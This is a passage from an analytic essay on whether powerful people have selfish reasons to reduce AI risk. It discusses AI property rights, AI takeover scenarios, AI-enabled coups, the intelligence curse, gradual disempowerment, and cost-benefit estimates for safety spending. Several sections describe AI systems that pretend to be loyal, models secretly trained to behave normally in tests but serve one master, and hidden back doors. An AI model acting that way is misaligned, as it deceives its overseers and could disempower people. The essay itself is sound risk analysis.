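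The best-known remark by an AI leader about shelters came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who told colleagues in 2023 that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human). The journalist Karen Hao reported this in the book *Empire of AI*, and Futurism notes that two other people who were present confirmed the mention of a bunker. According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Sutskever's reason was that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology and the scientists would need protection. He was worried about people rather than an AI takeover, and a bunker makes more sense against people than against a superintelligence.

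Some preparations seem to be about AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that some early Anthropic employees were thinking of buying remote land in the US so that they could leave quickly if AI went wrong, according to *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu also reports that Sam Altman told The New Yorker ten years earlier that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California he could fly to.

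These purchases are poor evidence that shelters would work. A billionaire can afford a bunker that has only a tiny chance of being useful, and may enjoy owning it. The writer Douglas Rushkoff, who has discussed such plans with several billionaires, told BBC Science Focus that they described them "not with horror but glee" (*Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers*). Someone who expects a bunker to fail against a superintelligence could still sensibly buy it for protection against riots, war and disease.

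### Would AIs respect human property?

Owners of capital would not need to hide if AIs left their property alone. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs might respect human property out of self-interest if the law let them earn wages, own things and make contracts. An AI with savings would lose from anything that made property less secure. If some AIs robbed humans, the others might fear being robbed next and so work and invest less, which would leave less for the thieves to buy.

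Assadi compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution and would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in everyone else's property.

In related arguments, humans play a more active part. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, which would give both sides something to gain from peace. Their proposal assumes that AIs would still want to hire humans. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that legal freedom would give AIs less reason to deceive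 people, because they could pursue their goals openly.

In Assadi's version, humans could live on rent and dividends while doing no useful work. This is the most hopeful version for a rich person. It would weaken the shared-interest argument, because someone with land and shares could live comfortably, while someone with only a salary would lose it and depend on support from others.

The main historical evidence for Assadi's view is the drop in production when the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories after 1917. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was going on at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this the seizures caused. Another important difference is that the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work they needed, whereas the humans in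 Assadi's future would produce nothing.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that AIs could agree to protect anyone who did useful work and exclude everyone else. Assadi replied that even a useful AI would expect newer models to make it obsolete, so it would not want a rule that let others rob the obsolete. Assadi also asked why humans could not be upgraded too, if upgrades could keep old AIs useful forever. Filan answered that AIs are probably much easier to study and modify than human brains.

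In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, so they would not need to judge one another by how they treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They argue that this arrangement obviously would not last, even though nobody could predict exactly how the humans would take over.

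Assadi thinks this exaggerates how well AIs could coordinate. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for an AI that is one itself, and if two AIs built a third to enforce a treaty, it might contain a hidden back door. Assadi also points out that Amazon is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but does not rob them. However, the ice cream seller is protected by courts and police that Amazon does not control, and humans would have no such protection after a takeover. The property-rights argument is therefore much stronger before a takeover, while humans can still vote, go to court or shut down data centres.

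Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else. A lone superintelligence would have no other AIs to reassure and no need for the existing economy. The chance of this depends partly on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, AI research could accelerate itself. Based on recent history, Assadi gives this condition about a 50% chance of being met, but expects shortages of chips and data to limit the acceleration, and so puts the chance of an explosion in software progress at 5–10%. A reader who shares Hubinger's worry about AI that may soon improve itself would put that chance higher and rely less on property law.

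Assadi's most worrying historical example is Tasmania, whose people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had lost much of their technology by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. The settlers slaughtered many of them and took everything. Assadi considers this the most plausible case in which stealing everything was rational for the settlers, and concludes that humans would be safer if AIs joined the economy gradually.

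Owning an AI company might give less protection than owning almost anything else. Assadi's proposal would end the ownership of AIs, and companies would have to persuade their AIs to repay the cost of training them. Assadi writes that only aligned AIs would choose to do so. If the AIs were misaligned, their builders' shares could pay nothing, even if the law protected everyone's houses and land.

### Would being useful to the AI help?

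*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that even an AI that cared nothing for humans might let them keep part of what they produced. Suppose an AI wants zinc and humans mine it. The AI could take everything now, leaving people little reason to mine, or take a regular share, like a tax.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from taxing. Let δ be how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. Adding up all future years, taxing is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing if:

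δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, then δ must be at least 80/95, or about 0.84. An AI with δ of 0.9 would get 200 from taxing and 145 from stealing. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it could have backups and live indefinitely.

Thompson also argues that if people could move to a rival AI's territory, each AI would have a reason to take less. If an AI had only one chance to take anything, people could refuse to produce a surplus unless it paid them in advance, and a patient enough AI might do so. So Thompson thinks the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and humans can neither punish it nor leave.

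The weak point is the assumption that the AI needs humans to do the mining. If its own robots could get 50 a year from the mine after a takeover, *s* would be higher than *T*, and the AI would do better by stealing, however patient it was. Yudkowsky's objection to relying on comparative advantage applies here too.

Even if Thompson is right, only people who could do useful work for the AI, such as repairing machines, would be worth keeping. A billionaire who lived on investments would have nothing to withhold. Thompson also notes that the model fits slavery as well as taxation. A patient slave-owner would feed and educate people if that made them more productive, but that would not protect a rich person's present way of life.

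### Would leaders be spared or targeted?

Political leaders and the heads of AI companies might be safer or more exposed than other people, but both views rest on reasoning rather than evidence.

An AI that did not yet have enough robots to act alone might need human allies who could approve chip deliveries, command soldiers or stop an investigation. Bribing or deceiving a president would therefore help it more than bribing or deceiving a shopkeeper. Leaders who cooperated might survive the fighting while many other people died. But they could not enforce the AI's promises once it could manage without them, and they would know enough about the takeover to threaten it if they changed their minds.

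Leaders' power may make them useful, but it also makes them obvious targets because they can use it against an AI. A president can order strikes on data centres, and the head of an AI company can have a model switched off. Senior AI researchers might be in even more danger, because people who could build a rival would be the biggest threat to an AI trying to prevent competition. Other humans could also endanger them, as Sutskever's reason for wanting a bunker implies.

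An AI would have much less reason to single out a farmer in a remote village than a president, because the farmer could neither help nor threaten it. Power could therefore shorten a person's life early in a takeover. Later, if nobody could threaten the AI anymore, the survival of both the president and the farmer would depend on whether its goals included keeping humans alive.

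## In which AI outcomes could the powerful gain while others lose?

The shared-interest argument works for misaligned AI because nobody controls it. Intent-aligned AI does what its controller wants, even at other people's expense. It would remove the danger of an AI takeover, but presidents, billionaires and the heads of AI companies could benefit, at least for a time, from some outcomes that are bad for most people. Concern for their own survival gives them much less reason to prevent those outcomes.

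### Seizing power with obedient AI

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. Obedient AI could do most of their work, so a small group might take power without persuading many people. Researchers call this an AI-enabled coup.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways AI could help the powerful gain at others' expense. A government might train its military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. A company might secretly train its models to behave normally in tests but serve the chief executive at critical moments. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass this loyalty on to later systems, including ones the army used. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also take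 control of many military systems at once.

A coup might not need a large force. A few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. But mature democracies almost never have coups, and the argument that AI will change this relies on reasoning about future systems.

Companies and governments could also gain from concentrated power without a coup. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of three large AI companies that collect huge amounts of data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. The companies make money and the government gains control, at the expense of the people under surveillance.

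In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers most people, and entrenches itself so firmly that nobody can reverse the concentration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the usual corrections would fail. AI could make them fail, because strikes do little harm to a government that needs no workers and an uprising has little chance against an automated army. Even the ruler's death might change nothing if AI systems kept carrying out the ruler's wishes.

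Few of today's powerful people would be among the winners. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and that company leaders have depended on boards and executives. Loyal AI would let a leader manage without these people, including a general who had helped the leader carry out an AI-enabled coup.

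80,000 Hours therefore argues that most powerful people have an interest in preventing this. If ten people are equally well placed to take control, each has a 10% chance of ruling and a 90% chance of living at the mercy of whoever does. A billionaire who already lives comfortably would probably be foolish to take that gamble. But someone with sole access to the best AI would have much better odds, and therefore much less reason to hold back. People can also be pushed to act first by fear that a rival will win.

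People plotting to seize power with an AI would have to trust it, because they could not ask many others to check it without revealing the plot. An AI that was only pretending to be loyal would then have a very good chance of taking power for itself. This risk might deter some people from trying.

AI companies have rules against helping with power grabs. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a 2025 account by Davidson and colleagues of how a small group could use AI to seize power, and notes that Anthropic's policies forbid helping with illegitimate concentration of power. It tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this varies with the user's nationality or language, or with whether the user is a person or an AI agent. Such tests can show whether a company's customers could misuse its model, but they offer less protection against the company's own leaders, who could train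 another version without the rule.

### When governments and companies no longer need workers

The powerful could also gain without breaking any laws. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because programmers could leave for a competitor. If AI did the same work better for less money, this spending would no longer pay for itself.

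The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from these resources has less reason to make its people productive.

Drago and Laine expect office workers to feel the effects first. Companies would begin by hiring fewer junior staff, because AI could do the simplest work. As the systems improved, layoffs would move up through management until only the top executives remained, and a few boards might eventually replace them too. A company that kept its staff out of kindness would lose business to competitors that didn't. Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses a one in three chance that wages will fall before 2045 to less than a person needs to live on.

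The main winners would be people who already owned a lot. Talent is hard to buy today because brilliant scientists and founders are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for someone else. An AI that did research would have none of these drawbacks, and people could run as many copies as they could afford chips for. Drago and Laine conclude that people with capital when AI replaces labour would have a permanent advantage, and hardly anyone else could work their way up to join them.

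Some rich people would still lose. The owner of a café chain would lose customers once those customers lost their wages, while a landlord or an energy company could make more money than ever.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

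Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers choose policies to stay in power, so their welfare spending depends on what they think threatens them. If they are right, the comparison with oil-rich states may make us too optimistic about AI. A sultan might build hospitals to prevent a rebellion, but a ruler with an automated army would have much less to fear from one.

Norway is the most hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. This suggests that people should secure a share of AI's profits while governments still need their citizens. The token tax paper likewise argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens.

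Drago and Laine also suggest tracking what share of government revenue in rich countries comes from AI companies and other big businesses, to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If this share rises towards these levels in rich countries, their governments will have less financial reason to care about workers.

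A selfish landowner would have little reason to prevent any of this, apart from fear of unrest. The landowner might even prefer it.

### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of their civilisation without a coup, an AI rebellion or even a plan. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well mainly because they depended on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did the work, less money would reach workers. If AI also chose suppliers and investments, human wishes would have less and less effect on what the economy produced.

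Governments would change in a similar way. They now depend on taxpayers, on officials who have some discretion in applying the law, and on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control in a democracy as running in both directions. Voters restrain the government by threatening to remove it, but a government can also restrain voters, for example by limiting free speech. AI could give governments more ways to control voters and less need for their cooperation.

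Cultures have also had limits on how much harm they could do, because an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that harmful ideas could survive without human followers if AI systems produced and spread them.

Trying to fix one part of society could weaken another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would rely on the government for their income when it no longer needed them.

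All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, because the harm would come from competition. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind companies that didn't, and a country that kept humans in charge of its army might fear falling behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. This implies that owners could gain first and lose later. The owner of a company run by AI would collect rising profits at first, but could later keep up with competitors only by leaving every important decision to systems that no human understood. By then, AI might also be doing most of the work of the courts and police that protected the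 owner's property.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the hope that humans could stay in charge by living off their investments, though it accepts that this is possible and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective. The hope is tempting to rich people because the early years would seem to confirm it.

Ordinary workers might also be slow to object. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over all of them.

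One objection is that people with obedient AI could ask it for a warning and then stop. Competition makes it unsafe for one company to stop alone, but governments can make rules for every company at once. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would spend some of their growing wealth on preventing such rules, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. That is a good reason to expect governments to act late, but they could still act, as they eventually did on tobacco.

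*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Engineered pandemics and other misuse

Obedient AI could also help someone cause a disaster without giving them any lasting power. A single willing group could release an engineered virus of the kind Nielsen fears. The virus could then infect the group's own members, families and allies, unless they had a vaccine or somewhere isolated to wait.

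An engineered pandemic is more like an AI takeover than a coup because it could endanger everyone, including the attackers. A billionaire would have a strong reason to prevent one, although living in a remote house might lower the risk a little. The danger to the attackers would not deter everyone. Some people are willing to die for a cause, and a government might release a virus because it wrongly believed that its vaccine would work.

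Other kinds of misuse are less likely to hurt the user. Someone who uses AI to steal money from strangers can get richer without facing a similar danger. Whether self-interest is enough to prevent misuse therefore depends on whether the harm can reach the people responsible.

One way to prevent catastrophic misuse is to keep the most dangerous AI in very few hands. 80,000 Hours accepts that the danger from bioweapons would be much lower if only one actor had such AI. But that actor would also have an advantage that could make a coup possible. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Drago and Laine would rather strengthen the world's defences against AI disasters, partly because fear of those disasters leads people to call for centralised control.

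### Who would win and who would lose?

The table compares these outcomes with a takeover by misaligned AI. The last column is a judgement about powerful people who are selfish but well informed.

| Outcome | Who is harmed | Who may gain | Does self-interest give the powerful a reason to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Nearly everyone | Nobody, or a few human allies for a while | Yes, a strong one |
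| AI-enabled coup | Most people, including rival leaders and officials who are no longer needed | The small group in control | Yes for most of them, but not for someone who expects to win |
| Intelligence curse | People who live on wages, and businesses that sell to them | Owners of land, energy, computing power and AI | Very little, apart from fear of unrest |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers first, and perhaps everyone later | Owners of capital in the early stages | Yes, but the gains come before the losses |
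| Engineered pandemic | Anyone who catches the disease, possibly including the attackers | Perhaps an attacker with a working vaccine | Yes, though isolation offers some protection |

### Whom would aligned AI serve?

One common view is that people would use obedient AI much as they already use money, mostly for themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, about 3% of a typical US household's spending went to gifts and charity, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Very rich people don't seem much more generous. Forbes estimated that the 400 richest Americans in 2023 had given away the equivalent of less than 6% of their combined wealth. On this view, solving alignment would make the people who control AI enormously richer but no more generous.

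The people who shape how AI behaves might not be the ones who built it. If companies compete for customers and obey ordinary laws, customers and regulators will have a lot of influence over its behavior. Many people could then benefit, even if nearly all of them were selfish.

The market is already quite concentrated. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. A government or a plotter would therefore have only a few companies to pressure or take over. These figures do not prove that any one company could dictate terms, because three companies can still compete fiercely.

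There is already evidence that alignment methods can serve whoever controls them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, explain that developers can filter a model's training data, train it to prefer some answers over others, or give it hidden instructions. Each method can stop a model from discussing a massacre as well as from explaining how to make a bomb.

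China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, when Grok, his company's chatbot, gave answers Elon Musk disagreed with, he publicly promised to "fix" them. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

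Censorship is far less extreme than a coup, but these cases show that a model can be made to obey without serving the public. The control can also be crude. Some of the changes to Grok, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led it to praise Hitler.

### Would a selfish ruler leave everyone else well off?

Even a mostly selfish ruler might treat people well if it took almost no effort or money. Suppose AI multiplied the world's output by a hundred and one person controlled all of it. Giving away 1% would provide everyone else with as much as the whole world produces today. Christiano makes a similar argument about misaligned AI, but it is stronger for a human ruler, because most humans clearly care a little about other people.

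80,000 Hours gives two more reasons for hope. Autocrats often jail critics because they fear losing power, and a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to. The winner might also be someone decent who took control reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a future in which voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear. A selfish person with no political ambitions might happily accept this.

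Present-day inequality is weak evidence about whether the rich would share if they could end poverty with a tiny fraction of their wealth, because even the three richest men have far too little to end it today. They have around $1 trillion between them, while over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If the three men gave away everything, each poor person would get at most $1,250, about 14 months' income at $3 a day.

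A better reason for pessimism is that people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and someone who didn't have them at first could acquire them after years of unchecked power. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. An indifferent AI would not want to humiliate or punish anyone, but a human ruler might. 80,000 Hours thinks the hopeful arguments deserve some weight but does not find them particularly compelling.

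Presidents and billionaires defeated by a new ruler would have the most influence to lose, as they would after an AI takeover. The ruler might also treat former rivals much more harshly than strangers.

### Does alignment work make control by a few easier?

Making AI obedient removes a danger to everyone, but it can also help a small group take control. Anyone planning a coup with unreliable AI has to worry that it will turn on them, and better alignment would remove that worry.

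Suppose, using invented figures, that without further alignment work there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 2% chance of an AI-enabled coup, and that the work lowers the first to 2% but raises the second to 6%. For someone who would lose in both cases, the total chance of disaster falls from 12% to 8%. For the person who would lead the coup, the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of ruling rises from 2% to 6%. A would-be dictator could therefore have an especially strong selfish reason to support alignment work.

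The bargain could also be worse for everyone else. If the chance of a coup rose to 12%, the total chance of disaster would rise from 12% to 14%. Ordinary people would then benefit only if living under the new rulers was sufficiently better than an AI takeover.

An appeal to self-interest can therefore attract allies who want AI to obey them. They would support research on controlling AI but might oppose limits on who controls it.

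Ball and Hackemann consider the view that alignment research should stop. Someone who holds this view might value jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, because they help people find information that a government wants to hide. However, jailbreaks could also help someone make a weapon. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping the research because criminals could do more harm with unprotected models, and because mistakes by AI become more dangerous as it acts with less supervision. They consider secure alignment "absolutely critical" if AI becomes able to do many far-reaching tasks on its own.

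Supporters of alignment work also reply that developers could limit an AI's obedience by training it to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of the company gave the order. Auditors could check models for secret loyalties, and better security could make it harder for anyone to add them. 80,000 Hours points out that such audits make it harder for people and AI systems to tamper with a model's goals, so the same work can reduce the danger from both.

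These protections depend on the institutions behind them. A ruler could change the law before ordering AI to follow it, and 80,000 Hours concedes that people in authority might remove safeguards that get in their way. Ball and Hackemann therefore want competing models and tests that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation. A citizen who discovers that one model withholds information can then switch to another.

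Drago and Laine want AI aligned to individual users, which would give ordinary people capable systems of their own. That would make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming lead. It could also make it easier for someone to engineer a virus, so it would work only alongside much better defences.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could push humans out of the decisions that matter even if each AI system is aligned. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, so that people could see their influence shrinking while they still had enough of it to respond.

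## How much is safety worth to a self-interested person, and who would pay for it?

Making AI safer takes money and probably delay, so a self-interested person needs to know how much to give up to lower their own risk of dying. Economists' standard way of pricing such risks suggests that safety is worth a lot to each person, but it also shows why hardly anyone would pay for it on their own.

### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

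The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death, expressed per death prevented. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die.

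Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that economists measure how much people value safety by asking what they would pay for it or by observing what they do. For example, people buy bike helmets and smoke alarms, and they demand higher wages for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

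Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $86,000.

Richer people will usually pay more for the same protection. Jones calculates that $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the same multiple held for everyone, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth 1.8 years of spending to anyone. Someone who spends $20 million a year should then be willing to pay $36 million for that.

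The method works best for small changes in risk. Researchers usually study risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. For a 10% risk, the same calculation gives $1 million, which most people could not pay however much they wanted to live.

### How family and patience change the sum

A purely selfish person has no reason to treat dying in an extinction differently from dying any other way. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows this with a simple model. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying from a cause that doesn't kill everyone, and *M* the yearly chance that everyone dies. The person's chance of being alive *t* years from now is (1 − *m*)<sup>t</sup>(1 − *M*)<sup>t</sup>, which stays the same if *m* and *M* are swapped.

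People who also care about their children have more to fear from extinction, because it would kill their children too. After an ordinary death, the children live on and can enjoy what their parent saved for them. So the $100,000 figure is probably too low for a parent who would also pay to protect their family.

Growiec and Prettner argue that believing in extinction can nevertheless weaken people's motive to prevent it, because people who expect to die sooner care less about the distant future. If *m*, the yearly risk of death from other causes, is 1%, a person has a 74% chance of being alive in 30 years. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction lowers this to 55%, which makes it less attractive to invest in anything that takes 30 years to pay off. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception covers a lot of AI safety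 work, which aims to lower a risk that may arrive within years.

Ordinary impatience may matter more. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year among adults, though estimates varied enormously. At that rate, a benefit loses about a quarter of its value for each year of waiting, so one worth $100,000 in ten years would be worth about $6,000 today. Jones assumes a much more patient person, for whom it would be worth about $90,000.

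### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think that catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade or two are at least this large, so Jones suggests that similar spending on AI safety could be worthwhile. But the 4% is what a frightened country gave up, and Jones accepts that there is little reason to think it was the right amount.

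He then models a selfish person who places no value on future generations and divides income between consumption and safety. In the model, AI might kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending more on safety makes this less likely but leaves the person less to consume in the meantime.

The answer depends on how much safety money can buy, and nobody has measured this. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% if people spend nothing, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would halve the rest, and spending another year's GDP would halve it again. After people have spent *k* years' worth of GDP:

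risk of extinction = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)<sup>k</sup>

Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The table shows how the optimal spending varies when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended spending, as a share of GDP each year |
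|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

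More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, because people need to spend less to remove most of the risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, choosing each assumption at random from a range. For example, the risk without spending varied from 0% to 2%, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and recommended spending was at least 1% in 86.5% of the simulations.

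These recommendations look much too high given the model's assumptions. In the central case, spending a year's GDP, or about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so a selfish person should spend nothing. The 15.8% figure seems to arise because the model includes the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one.

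The case for spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. If it were 5%, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the first dollars would each buy about $2 worth of safety. That survey question also covered disempowerment, so 5% may be too high for the risk of death. But the central case may also underestimate what the first dollars could achieve, since people have spent so little on AI safety so far.

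Jones (2026) gives a more modest figure in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford graduates. He says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on safety, about a third of 1% of US GDP. That is roughly $300 per American, which would be worthwhile, at $10 million per life, if it cut each person's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the simulations, but it still requires a guess about how much the spending would reduce that risk.

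Some other estimates are far higher because they measure something different. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, considers what a planner acting for all humanity would give up to remove the risk entirely. In one case, AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year but has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. The planner would give up 87.5% of humanity's consumption every year to remove that risk. At that rate of growth, people would return to their old standard of living within eight years, which makes the figure less strange. But the planner cares about an endless future that a selfish person would not live to see, and nobody is offering to remove the whole risk.

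### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley argue that applying the same test to global catastrophes would justify much more spending, even if future generations did not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider AI disasters, nuclear wars and engineered pandemics together.

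Their estimates of the danger come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together, these give about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

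Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole set would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their sum then goes as follows:

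1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill an American with a probability of 5/9. Lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only after ten years. Reducing it by 7% a year, the highest rate the government recommends, leaves $646 billion.

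About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. The precautions therefore pass the cost-benefit test even without counting foreigners or people born later. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The weak point is the assumption that the precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds consistent with what we know about ours and judging that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement. The assumed reduction per dollar is also about twenty times that in Jones's central case, although it covers dangers other than AI.

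AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of the total. Counting only Americans alive today, spending that much would pass the test if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. We can't be confident either way about whether $10 billion of research would achieve even this. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. That figure is probably out of date, but even ten times as much would come to only $10 billion over a decade.

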